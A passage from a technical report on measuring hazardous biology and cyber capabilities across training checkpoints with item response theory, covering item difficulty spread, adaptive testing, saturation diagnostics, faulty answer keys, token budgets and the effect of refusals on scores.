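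Under IRT, a test can still measure a model whose ability falls in a gap between item difficulties, because a rise in ability also improves the model's chances on items either side of the gap. In the spread test, the standard error halfway between two difficulties is still 0.29. With 20 items at each of −3, 0 and 3, it would rise to 0.36 halfway between neighbouring difficulties. Gaps matter more if a model improves only on items inside them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proved that a benchmark can miss such an improvement however many times the tester repeats it, and found a gap of at least a tenth of the difficulty range in 8 of 25 popular benchmarks.

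### The range of the run and the room above it

The tester can estimate where the run will start on the calibrated scale by scoring early checkpoints of a previous run, or small open models. The easiest items only need to be easy enough to measure the weakest checkpoint whose score could affect a forecast or a decision.

The upper end is harder to set because the final ability is unknown. If the previous run ended at an ability of 1.5 and a scaling forecast puts the new one at 2.5, with a standard error of 0.5, the new run could plausibly end at 3.5, two standard errors above the forecast. Better elicitation can raise the result further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59% on a 32-step simulated network attack when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

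Headroom is the range above the predicted end point. In the 60-item example, a checkpoint that unexpectedly reached an ability of 4.5 would have a standard error of 0.61. Adding 12 items of difficulty 4.5 would reduce it to 0.33. Each further 1.5 units of range requires another 12 items, which add almost no precision until the model's ability approaches their difficulty.

A test can be very hard on average and still have little headroom. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, studied Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. On 428 of its multiple-choice questions, 29 released models averaged 17%. Yet the information peaked at an ability of −0.35 and fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. The exact position of the peak changed when the team restarted the fit from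 different random values. The team also had to leave out 85 questions that all 29 models failed, and these may be the ones that would separate stronger models. (The previous section describes how to give such items a provisional rating.)

### More items near the decision level

An even spread is a sensible default when the tester doesn't know where along the scale models will differ. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves that it is then the only choice that protects fully against the worst case. A safety tester usually knows more, because only some abilities trigger a decision.

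Company frameworks seldom state the decision level as a number. Stelling and colleagues describe one framework that calls first for open benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, then for questions scored relative to expert ability. They scored it 10% for how quantitative its thresholds were. The tester can translate such wording into an ability level by choosing tasks that represent the danger and agreeing on a success rate. If the agreed rate is 50% and the tasks have similar difficulties, the decision level is their average difficulty.

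Baker's textbook shows how to build a ten-item test around a cut-off of −1. In the first attempt, the difficulties run from −1.8 to 0 and the discriminations from 1.0 to 1.5. In the improved version, the difficulties lie between −1.2 and −0.8 and the discriminations between 1.6 and 1.9. The standard error at the cut-off, calculated with the information formula, falls from 0.53 to 0.36 without any extra items.

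For a training run, the tester needs a compromise between such a test and an even spread. If the decision level is 1.5, the tester could place 28 of the 60 items there and 8 at each of the other four difficulties. Compared with an even spread, this lowers the standard error at the decision level from 0.29 to 0.23. The standard error stays at 0.29 at an ability of 0 and falls slightly at 3, because the added items are close enough to help. Early checkpoints are measured less precisely, as the standard error at −3 rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

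The gain can change when a developer has to act. To be 95% confident that a checkpoint is below the decision level, the developer needs an estimate at least 0.48 units below that level with evenly spread items, or 0.38 units below with concentrated items. If the estimate is higher than that, the developer should treat the checkpoint as possibly over the level.

There may be more than one decision level. Anterola and colleagues propose a series for cyber attacks, running from assistance with multi-step operations to autonomous intrusion against hardened targets. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They want the lower end of an exact confidence interval to exceed zero so that the decision does not depend on one lucky attempt, but a single success is enough to meet that requirement.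 If the lower end had to exceed 5%, the model would need at least three completions in ten attempts.

Among released models, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed two and Mythos Preview completed six. The difference between two and six could easily be chance (p = 0.17, two-sided test). A tester who has to decide at this level needs several different attacks of similar difficulty, not just more attempts at one.

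### Paying for hard items

Hard items cost the most to write, check and run. To minimize total error variance on a fixed budget, the tester should make the number of items in each difficulty band roughly proportional to √(importance ÷ cost). Suppose a hard item costs 25 times as much as an easy one. If errors matter equally in both bands, the tester should buy one hard item for every five easy ones. If errors near the hard items matter 25 times as much, the tester should buy equal numbers of each. The rule simplifies by treating each band separately, but it shows why a test built to the lowest cost per item will usually have too few hard items.

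A full benchmark can be too costly to run at every development step. For this reason, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cyber models, used 200 representative tasks from the 1,507 in the CyberGym benchmark for routine testing, which cut the workload by 87%. A representative subset has the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, so if the benchmark has too few hard tasks, the subset will too.

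Rewriting existing items is a less laborious way to fill gaps in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* had a language model rewrite nearby items, then estimated each new version's difficulty from the answers of calibration models. Adding three items per benchmark, all subject to expert review, reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, close to the best possible reduction of 35%. The method works best within the difficulty range the calibration models cover. For hazardous items, the rewriting model would also have to run in-house and not refuse the task.

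The tester can assemble the test using a procedure by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, which *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) describes.

1. Draw the information wanted at each ability. A standard error of 0.20 at the decision level needs information of 25, and 0.35 elsewhere needs about 8.
2. Choose items for the parts of the curve that are hardest to fill, which here are usually the top and the decision level.
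3. Recalculate the total after each addition.
4. Stop when the total is close enough to the target everywhere.

A program that picks only the most informative items may choose a cluster of highly discriminating ones and leave other difficulties uncovered. WMDP-Bio is prone to this because its items varied most in discrimination among the six safety benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues fitted. When they took items in turn from four difficulty bands, the resulting ranking correlated with the full test at 0.87 with 78 items and 0.91 with 234, almost the same as for their fixed set chosen without bands.

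### A plan in difficulty bands

The table shows a plan, with illustrative numbers, for a run expected to go from about −3 to 2.5, with a decision level at 1.5. The cyber test is smaller because its tasks cost more.

| Difficulty | Biology items | Number | Cyber items | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About −3 | General textbook knowledge | 15 | Basic commands and short programs | 10 |
| About −1.5 | Reading standard protocols and results | 15 | Recognising common types of bug | 10 |
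| About 0 | Explaining why a routine experiment failed | 20 | Short, single-skill security puzzles | 12 |
| About 1.5 (decision level) | Troubleshooting that specialists often get wrong | 40 | Puzzles that combine several skills | 24 |
| About 3 | Planning and correcting a long project | 20 | Attacks on small simulated networks | 12 |
| About 4.5 (headroom) | Problems that few specialists solve | 10 | Long attacks on defended simulated networks | 6 |

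If every item had a discrimination of a = 1.5 and there were no guessing, the biology test would have a standard error of 0.18 at the decision level and no more than about 0.31 anywhere from −3 to 4.5. The cyber test would have a standard error of 0.23 at the decision level and 0.40 at the top. Real tests would have larger standard errors, because some items will have lower discrimination and some will depend on each other.

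Published cyber tests already mix kinds of task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 50 challenges from the security firm Irregular, each with a difficulty rating. Of these, 40 test single skills and 10 test long operations. Beam did much worse on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Its ability could lie between the two groups, or the hard challenges could be far more difficult than the medium ones. Putting the challenges on a common scale would distinguish these explanations.

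### Whether easy and hard items measure one thing

In the plan above, the easiest items mostly test knowledge, and the hardest test whether a model can carry out a long piece of work. If these are separate skills, the plan breaks IRT's assumption of a single ability.

Suppose the 36 items at −3, −1.5 and 0 test knowledge and the 24 at 1.5 and 3 are long tasks. Pretraining teaches the model enough to pass nearly all the knowledge items. Reinforcement learning then raises its skill at long tasks by three units, from −3 to 0. The expected number of long tasks it passes rises only from 0 to 1.3 out of 24, so its estimated ability barely changes. The test has a floor effect in the middle of its range, even though its difficulties are evenly spread.

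The tester can fix this by adding short, easy tasks that require action and hard questions that require only specialist knowledge, so that the kinds overlap and each covers most of the difficulty range. This also makes the single-scale assumption testable. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the two-parameter formula predicts that a model with higher ability is more likely to succeed on every item. A checkpoint that improves at long tasks but not at recall contradicts that prediction.

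*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that language models, unlike people, may fit a single scale of ability because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in HLE. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers, which is within the range that chance produces when there is only one ability. In simulations with 29 models, this check detected separate subject abilities 79% of the time when they correlated at 0.8, but only about a third of the time at 0.9.

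Another of their checks gave evidence against a single ability. The median correlation between model rankings in different subjects was 0.43, whereas a single ability would have given about 0.68. Comparing subjects is also a lenient test of the assumption, since every item was a multiple-choice exam question. Neither result shows that recalling facts and attacking a network depend on the same ability.

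Correlations between finished models can also mislead because a strong released model has usually had both extensive pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning, so its knowledge and its skill at long tasks are both high. Within one run, the two can rise months apart. The tester therefore has to check the assumption on checkpoints, preferably from both before and after the switch to reinforcement learning.

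A tester can check directly whether a single scale fits by scoring each checkpoint twice, once on the knowledge items and once on the tasks, using difficulties from one joint calibration. Suppose the knowledge items give an ability of 1.2 and the tasks give 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.3. The difference is 2.4 times its own standard error, which is evidence against a single scale. The tester should define the groups before looking at the answers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* notes that an exploratory analysis finds its dimensions in the data and interprets them afterwards, so the data can't refute them.

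A single scale is defensible when the items share a format, the kinds of item overlap in difficulty, and the two estimates agree at checkpoints throughout the run. A set of security puzzles of increasing length might meet these conditions. Within biology or cyber, multiple-choice knowledge questions and long agent tasks should have separate scales unless the check supports combining them. Anterola and colleagues would also track vulnerability discovery separately from exploit development. They cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development but found its advantage in discovery less clear.

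Separate scales are less precise because each has fewer items. Dividing 60 items into two similar sets of 30 raises each standard error by 41%, from 0.29 to 0.41 in the middle of the evenly spread test. A statistical model that estimates several abilities at once could recover some of that precision by using the correlations between them, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from such models than from a separate scale for each benchmark. If the budget allows only one well-measured scale, it should measure the skill on which the safety decision depends, and the tester can track the other skill with a shorter test.

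## Matching items to each checkpoint with adaptive testing

A test that covers a whole training run needs items of widely varying difficulty, so most of them are too easy or too hard for any one checkpoint. In adaptive testing, a program avoids this by choosing each next item based on the answers so far. Educational testers developed the method for people, and Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models as Fluid Benchmarking.

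### The testing loop

The tester first calibrates the items and freezes their parameters. For each checkpoint, the program then works as follows.

1. Set the ability estimate to a starting value, usually 0, and give the item that is most informative there. Every checkpoint therefore gets the same first item.
2. Mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Re-estimate the checkpoint's ability from all its answers so far, combined with a prior.
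4. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the new estimate, and give the item with the most.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the checkpoint has answered a set number of items, or until the standard error is low enough.

Suppose a bank has items spaced 0.1 apart in difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing, and the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Because the discriminations are equal, the most informative item is the one closest in difficulty to the current estimate. The table shows a weak and a strong checkpoint each taking four items.

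| Step | Weak: item difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Strong: item difficulty | Answer | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | wrong | −1.0 | 0.0 | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | wrong | −1.8 | 1.0 | right | 1.8 |
| 3 | −1.8 | wrong | −2.4 | 1.8 | wrong | 1.3 |
| 4 | −2.4 | right | −2.0 | 1.3 | right | 1.7 |

After four items, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7. The weak checkpoint would almost certainly have failed all four of the strong checkpoint's items, so they would have given only a tenth as much information about it. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes roughly 20 well-matched items, while the evenly spread test uses 60 to reach about the same precision.

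### Results from six training runs

Hofmann and colleagues tested the loop on public checkpoints from the pretraining runs of six models: Amber-6.7B, K2-65B, two OLMo models and two Pythia models. They used item parameters from the 102 calibration models described earlier. They took between 61 and 94 evenly spaced checkpoints from each run and tested every checkpoint on six benchmarks: ARC Challenge (school science), GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (common sense). This produced 2,802 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark, with more than 13 million answers.

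They judged each method on three measures. The first is how steadily the score changed during training, measured as the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score. They ignored the sign, so a steady decline counted as much as a steady rise. The second, step-to-step variation, is the sum of all the movements between neighbouring checkpoints divided by the net change over the run, and is about 1 for a perfectly steady curve. The third is how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. The table gives the averages for tests of 100 items.

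| Items and score | Rank correlation with training time | Step-to-step variation | Error in predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage right | 0.64 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 0.71 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 0.85 | 6.1 | 8.7 |

The middle row shows that scoring with IRT accounts for most of the improvement in predicted rank, while adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in variation. The method's advantage is largest for short tests. Ten adaptive items gave a rank correlation of 0.76, almost as high as the 0.79 from 500 random items.

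The variation measure becomes very large when a model barely improves over the run. On MMLU, where several of these models probably stayed near chance, random selection gave a variation of 49.7. Without MMLU, the averages for 100 items would be 13.8 for random selection and 6.0 for adaptive selection. Adaptive selection still more than halves the variation, but the gain is smaller than in the headline figures.

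Adaptive selection also postponed a ceiling effect. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its percentage score on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively selected items kept rising to the end. Over the whole run, the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score was 0.91 with random items and 0.99 with adaptive ones. Adaptive selection helps only while the bank still has items near the model's ability.

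The number of items needed for a given precision changed during training. In a separate trial on OLMo1-7B, also with HellaSwag, the program stopped testing each checkpoint once the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. That took about 20 items at the start of the run and more than 80 midway. A fixed 50-item test would have been longer than necessary for some checkpoints and too short for others.

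The program also picked fewer mislabelled items than random selection did. Using an existing list of label errors in MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in each random set of 100 and 0.01 in each adaptive set. Such items tend to have low discrimination, so the program seldom picks them if its estimates of discrimination are good.

### The dispute over variance

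A year earlier, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, warned against using IRT to shorten tests for checkpoints, under the heading "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs". They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point and saved 21 checkpoints of each. They compared full benchmarks with tinyBenchmarks, which are published 100-item subsets chosen with the help of IRT.

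On HellaSwag, the standard deviation across the ten runs rose from 0.21 points on the full benchmark to 2.06 on the subset. Scores also rose less steadily during training. On GSM8K, their Kendall rank correlation with training time fell from 0.74 on the full benchmark to 0.32 on the subset. In a comparison of 70 models, the subsets reversed the full benchmark's order for up to 12% of pairs.

Any short test would produce much of this increase. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, so cutting it to 100 should multiply the sampling error by about ten, and the standard deviation did rise about tenfold. But length can't explain all of it, because Hofmann and colleagues found a step-to-step variation of 30.5 with tinyBenchmarks, compared with 19.8 with 100 random items. They agree that these IRT subsets are noisy, but attribute the noise to the fixed choice of items, since their own method also uses IRT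 and reduced the variation to 6.1.

This reply is convincing for changes within a run, but it doesn't fully answer the original criticism, which was mainly about differences between runs with different random starting points. Hofmann and colleagues had no repeated runs of this kind. A developer who wants to know whether one training recipe produces more hazardous skill than another still lacks direct evidence that adaptive testing makes the comparison more reliable.

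Madaan and colleagues also measured how well each item separated models, first among weaker models and then among the 14 strongest. Items that separated the weaker models well often did not separate the strongest. An adaptive program uses such estimates to choose items, so late in a run it may favour items that no longer provide much information.

### Where to start and when to stop

Later methods change the starting estimate or the stopping rule. Li and colleagues stop the test when the standard error reaches a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. With a target of 0.1, their program, ATLAS, used 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 calibrated items on average. Its estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random items.

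If the standard error were accurate, a target of 0.1 would give an average error of about 0.08, half the average error the team observed. They used a different estimation method for the full set of items, which may explain part of the gap. A tester should still check the reported precision against a few full-length tests before relying on it to end a test early.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive method that stops testing when confidence in the order of every pair of neighbours in a ranking reaches 95%. The method also accepts scores between 0 and 1, which would suit partial credit on a cyber range. On five text-generation tasks, it used 2% of the items to produce rankings that had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than random selection. The savings from using fewer items offset the work of calibration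 only after about 70 model evaluations. A developer testing 80 checkpoints could reach that point within one run, but one testing five could not.

When a test informs a safety decision, it can reasonably stop once the estimate is clearly above or below the decision level. If that level is 1.5, the weak checkpoint in the worked example is more than four standard errors below it after four items, while the strong one needs many more items. The tester should still set a minimum test length. A program that checks for 95% confidence after every item will sometimes reach it by chance, so the overall error rate will be higher than 5% unless the stopping rule corrects for repeated checks.

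The starting estimate matters most when each task is expensive. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that one run of an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. They predicted the ability of each of 30 new agents by adding the known ability of its model to that of its scaffold (the tools and prompts around the model). Before any testing, this prediction was off by 0.79 units on average. Random task selection with a weak prior needed about 10 tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods performed about equally.

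In a training run, the tester can use the previous checkpoint's estimated ability to choose the first item, but should keep a wide prior for the score. A narrow prior centered on the old estimate is efficient if growth is steady, but it can hide the jump that the tester is looking for. Suppose the last estimate was 0, the tester uses it as a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the new checkpoint's ability is 2. Even if the checkpoint passes its first ten items, the estimate rises only to about 0.5. With the wide prior from the worked example, three successes raise it to 2.4.

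### When random selection does as well

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?* They warn that random sampling can remain competitive, especially when new models are much stronger than the old ones. In the safety benchmarks described earlier, random selection had caught up with adaptive selection on most tests by 50 items. The advantage of adaptive selection lasted longer when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined all eight benchmarks into one score. With 25 items, adaptive selection had 22% less error than random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it.

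Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection should help most when items vary widely in discrimination, as they do in WMDP-Bio. But this rule of thumb can fail, as it did on SafetyBench, another of their benchmarks, where items varied almost as much. Adaptive selection was clearly better there with 19 items, but random selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

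A likely cause is again the small calibration sample, because the program tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. If an item's discrimination is estimated at 3 but is really 1.5, the program calculates up to four times the item's true information. A test of such items would report half its true standard error.

| Method | Who took the test | Stopping rule | Main result |
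|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Checkpoints of six runs | Fixed length or target precision | Variation of 6.1, against 19.8 for random items |
| Li and colleagues | Released models | Target precision, 30 to 500 items | 41 items on HellaSwag beat 100 random ones |
| Balkır and colleagues | Released models | Neighbours in confident order | 2% of items used |
| Ge and colleagues | Coding agents | Fixed number of tasks | Benefit mostly gone by 40 tasks |
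| Spagliardi and colleagues | Released models | Fixed length | On WMDP-Bio, 0.90 with 78 items, against 0.86 for random items |

None of these studies shows that adaptive testing tracks biology or cyber skill through a training run. Only the first used checkpoints, but its benchmarks measured general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and only the last included a hazardous-capability test. Hofmann and colleagues expect the method to be useful in post-training too, but they tested it only in pretraining.

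### Small banks and expensive tasks

HellaSwag has thousands of items near almost any ability, but a set of cyber tasks may have a dozen. With a small item bank, adaptive testing can save items but can't make the result more precise than the full test. In the evenly spread 60-item test, a checkpoint of ability −3 needs only the 24 items at difficulties −3 and −1.5, which give a standard error of 0.33, the same as all 60. A checkpoint of ability 0 needs the 36 items in the middle three groups. Multiple-choice questions cost very little to run, so the tester may as well give the whole test. For agent tasks, skipping 24 to 36 of the 60 could save most of a day's computing or thousands of dollars.

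Adaptive testing also takes longer, because each choice depends on the previous result. Twenty tasks of eight hours each take almost a week in sequence. Running five at a time and updating the estimate after each batch reduces this to 32 hours. If costs differ widely, the program can choose the task with the most information per dollar. Over a long test, this favours short tasks, so the tester should reserve some of the budget for long ones.

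Refusals can also affect which items the test selects. A post-trained checkpoint that refuses the hazardous items will get easier ones until it reaches ordinary biology, which it answers well. Its record then looks like that of a model with basic knowledge and no hazardous skill. The program should therefore record refusals separately and, when refusals become common, either pause or switch to a helpful-only version of the checkpoint.

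### Repeated items and fixed forms

A checkpoint retains nothing from earlier tests, so repeating an item does no harm by itself. Repetition becomes a risk if the items or the model's answers enter later training data, or if the developer adjusts the training to change the score. Adaptive testing exposes fewer items per session but reuses the most discriminating ones often. Li and colleagues reduce this reuse by choosing at random among the five most informative items. No item appeared in more than 12% of their tests, and two tests shared 11 to 23% of their items on average. Those figures come from large banks and models of very different ability. Tests of neighbouring checkpoints would share far more items, and a bank with 12 items at each difficulty has little room for rotation.

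An outside auditor may prefer a fixed form, in which every checkpoint answers the same items. Anyone can check the score by counting correct answers, and two scores can be compared without trusting a statistical model. Ling and colleagues note that adaptive testing gives each model a different sequence of items, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce, and they recommend keeping complete logs. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when efficiency matters most and fixed subsets when comparability and simplicity matter most.

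A developer can run an adaptive test at frequent checkpoints and also use a fixed form centred on the decision level. The fixed form would be run at a few checkpoints agreed in advance, and whenever the adaptive estimate comes close to the decision level. The log for the adaptive test should contain the item bank version, the item order, every answer and the random seed, so the auditor can replay each choice of item.

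### Items above the calibrated range

When an adaptive program tests a checkpoint stronger than the calibration models, it quickly reaches the items that none of those models solved. These items all have the same top difficulty rating, so the program has no basis for choosing among them.

The resulting estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose ten unsolved items are all listed at difficulty 3, but five are really at difficulty 6. A checkpoint with ability 4.5 would pass, on average, about 4.5 of the five easier items and 0.5 of the five harder ones. From five passes out of ten, the program would estimate its ability at 3. If the decision level were 4, a developer could then wrongly conclude that the checkpoint had not reached it.

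Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters regularly with results from new models. Between updates, the tester can use provisional ratings to choose among the unsolved items, but not to estimate ability. Once the program runs out of calibrated items near the checkpoint's ability, the tester should report the estimate as a lower limit.

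## Telling a saturated test from a model that has stopped improving

If the score stays flat over the last checkpoints of a run, the model may have stopped improving. But the test may also have too few hard items, or some of its answer keys may be wrong. Agents may also be hitting a token limit, or the model may have learned to refuse.

### A diagnostic procedure

1. Compare the score with the highest attainable one. If 8% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores about 92%, so a run that levels off at 91% has almost reached the ceiling. A run that levels off at 70% has not, and the cause lies elsewhere.
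2. Calculate the test information at the checkpoint's estimated ability. In the evenly spread 60-item test described earlier, a gain between two checkpoints has to be about 0.8 units to be significant at an ability of 1.5, but about 1.7 units at 4.5. A flat curve is good evidence of a stall only where the test could have registered the growth the developer expected.
3. Look at the hardest items separately, choosing them before seeing the answers. Suppose two checkpoints take the same 200 items. On 180 ordinary items, ten answers change from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong. On the 20 hardest, eight change to right and one to wrong. The total rises by only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26), but the change on the hard items is significant (p = 0.04).
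4. Check how each failed attempt ended. Rerun those that hit a token limit with a larger budget, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
5. Check other measures that can still move, such as the probability of the right answer or the steps completed on a cyber range. Those with a high signal-to-noise ratio earlier in the run are the best candidates. On AISI's security puzzles, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve and succeeded more consistently. Both measures could go on changing after the share of tasks solved has levelled off.

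A stall is the best explanation if the test can still detect differences in skill at the model's level, the failures are genuine and the other measures are flat too. The stall may be temporary, because a later stage of training can improve the skill again. A change in another measure doesn't always mean the skill has improved. For example, a model may use fewer tokens because its developer trained it to be brief.

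### Wrong answer keys

One general biology question in MMLU asks for a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the answer key marks the destruction of the ozone layer as correct, although another option, a fall in the supply of animal food, fits the definition. A checkpoint that guesses gets credit for such an item a quarter of the time, but one that knows the right answer never does.

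A small random sample gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. If experts check 50 items and find four wrong keys, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 19%, which puts the ceiling between 81% and 98%. Checking the items that the latest checkpoint failed is more efficient. If the checkpoint got 182 of 200 right and 16 of the 18 failures have wrong keys, only two real failures remain. The experts should also check some of the passes, because the model may have matched wrong keys on those items.

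Items that nearly every model fails will include both faulty items and valuable ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked a set of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions by reviewing each one that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, and the others were hard or depended on an image or another question.

Faulty tests have slowed progress on at least one major coding benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, mostly automatic tests that required one specific implementation or checked for features the problem description never mentioned.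 That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable, the ceiling would be about 84%, three points above the best score.

Models can exceed such a ceiling if they have seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's later release notes.

To find a test's ceiling, a tester should subtract only the items on which a correct answer would fail, rather than all the flawed items. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Yet the best models already passed 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks are easier because their tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

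### Finding wrong keys with item response theory

The formulas introduced earlier assume that a strong enough model always succeeds. A fourth parameter, d, relaxes this by giving each item its own ceiling:

P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

As ability rises, the chance of matching the key approaches d. A low d may mean that the key is wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this formula to 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven general benchmarks. They first estimated the models' abilities from items whose answers tracked overall performance. They held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, stronger models are less likely to match the key, so an item is suspect if that version explains its answers better.

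The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. These percentages are based on labels from GPT-5.4, not human experts. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so errors that strong models share could make the method look more accurate than it is.

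A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% accuracy in the top 200. Ranking them by low discrimination gave 72.5%. The fourth parameter also needs many models. Its accuracy in the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting disagreements reached 75%. A developer who can show secret hazardous items to only a few in-house models may therefore do just as well with the count.

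Neither method can distinguish a wrong answer key from a question that misleads strong models. On some items, weak models guess while strong models agree on a plausible wrong answer. In a virology test, that answer could be a textbook belief that specialists know to be false, which makes the item worth keeping. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as a list for review. They also excluded from the fit every item on which all the generative models gave the same answer, so an expert still needs to check any item that every model fails. If later checkpoints in a run start to refuse, they also fail items that earlier ones passed, so the tester should remove refusals before the audit.

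Items with known wrong answer keys can still help detect whether benchmark data has leaked into training. In the study, one model trained to rate other models' answers agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on one group of benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. This could mean it had seen the benchmark data. A developer could exclude such items from the score but keep running them, and investigate if a checkpoint starts to match the wrong keys.

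### Token limits as false ceilings

A token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens. With a fixed token budget, scores can therefore level off even when the model has the skill for longer tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how scores change as models are allowed more tokens. The cyber part of their study covered 71 security puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million. Each model attempted every task five times. The software reported whether an agent had succeeded but gave no feedback on partial progress.

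All ten models tested on the puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on the network were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

The study's rule for "still improving" is easy to satisfy. A curve counted as flat if the last doubling of the token budget added less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points for the doubling. With 355 attempts at the puzzles, two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to count as improvement. The size of the gains is more informative. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

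The token budget also affects estimates of progress. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, time horizons rose about 60% more steeply at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Removing the token limit can thus reveal that the test is too easy. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

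At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, all 355 attempts at the puzzles would cost about $3,500 per checkpoint, so a tester may prefer to rerun only the failures that hit the token limit. If the score rises, the original plateau was at least partly false. If it doesn't, the tester has ruled out only a shortage of tokens, because a better way of managing the agent's memory or tools might still help.

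Larger token budgets raise scores less on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. They did not include a hazardous-biology test, so a biology tester would have to find a sufficient budget by trial and error. They also did not follow one model through training. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to work on problems for longer, its later checkpoints may hit a token limit that earlier ones never reached.

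### Refusals and the version to test

Refusals can keep a score flat while ability rises. Suppose a model goes from being able to answer 80% of items to 90%, but also learns to refuse 11% of items, spread evenly across the test. Its score stays at about 80%.

Evaluators commonly either count a refusal as zero or leave it out of the score. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) explains that the first method describes the deployed model, while the second describes the model when it is willing to do the task. Neither method reliably measures the model's ability. Suppose a model could answer 156 of 160 ordinary items and 24 of the 40 most hazardous ones, a score of 90%. If it refuses all 40 hazardous items, it scores 78% with refusals counted as zero and 97.5% with them left out. The second figure is too high because the refused items were also the hardest.

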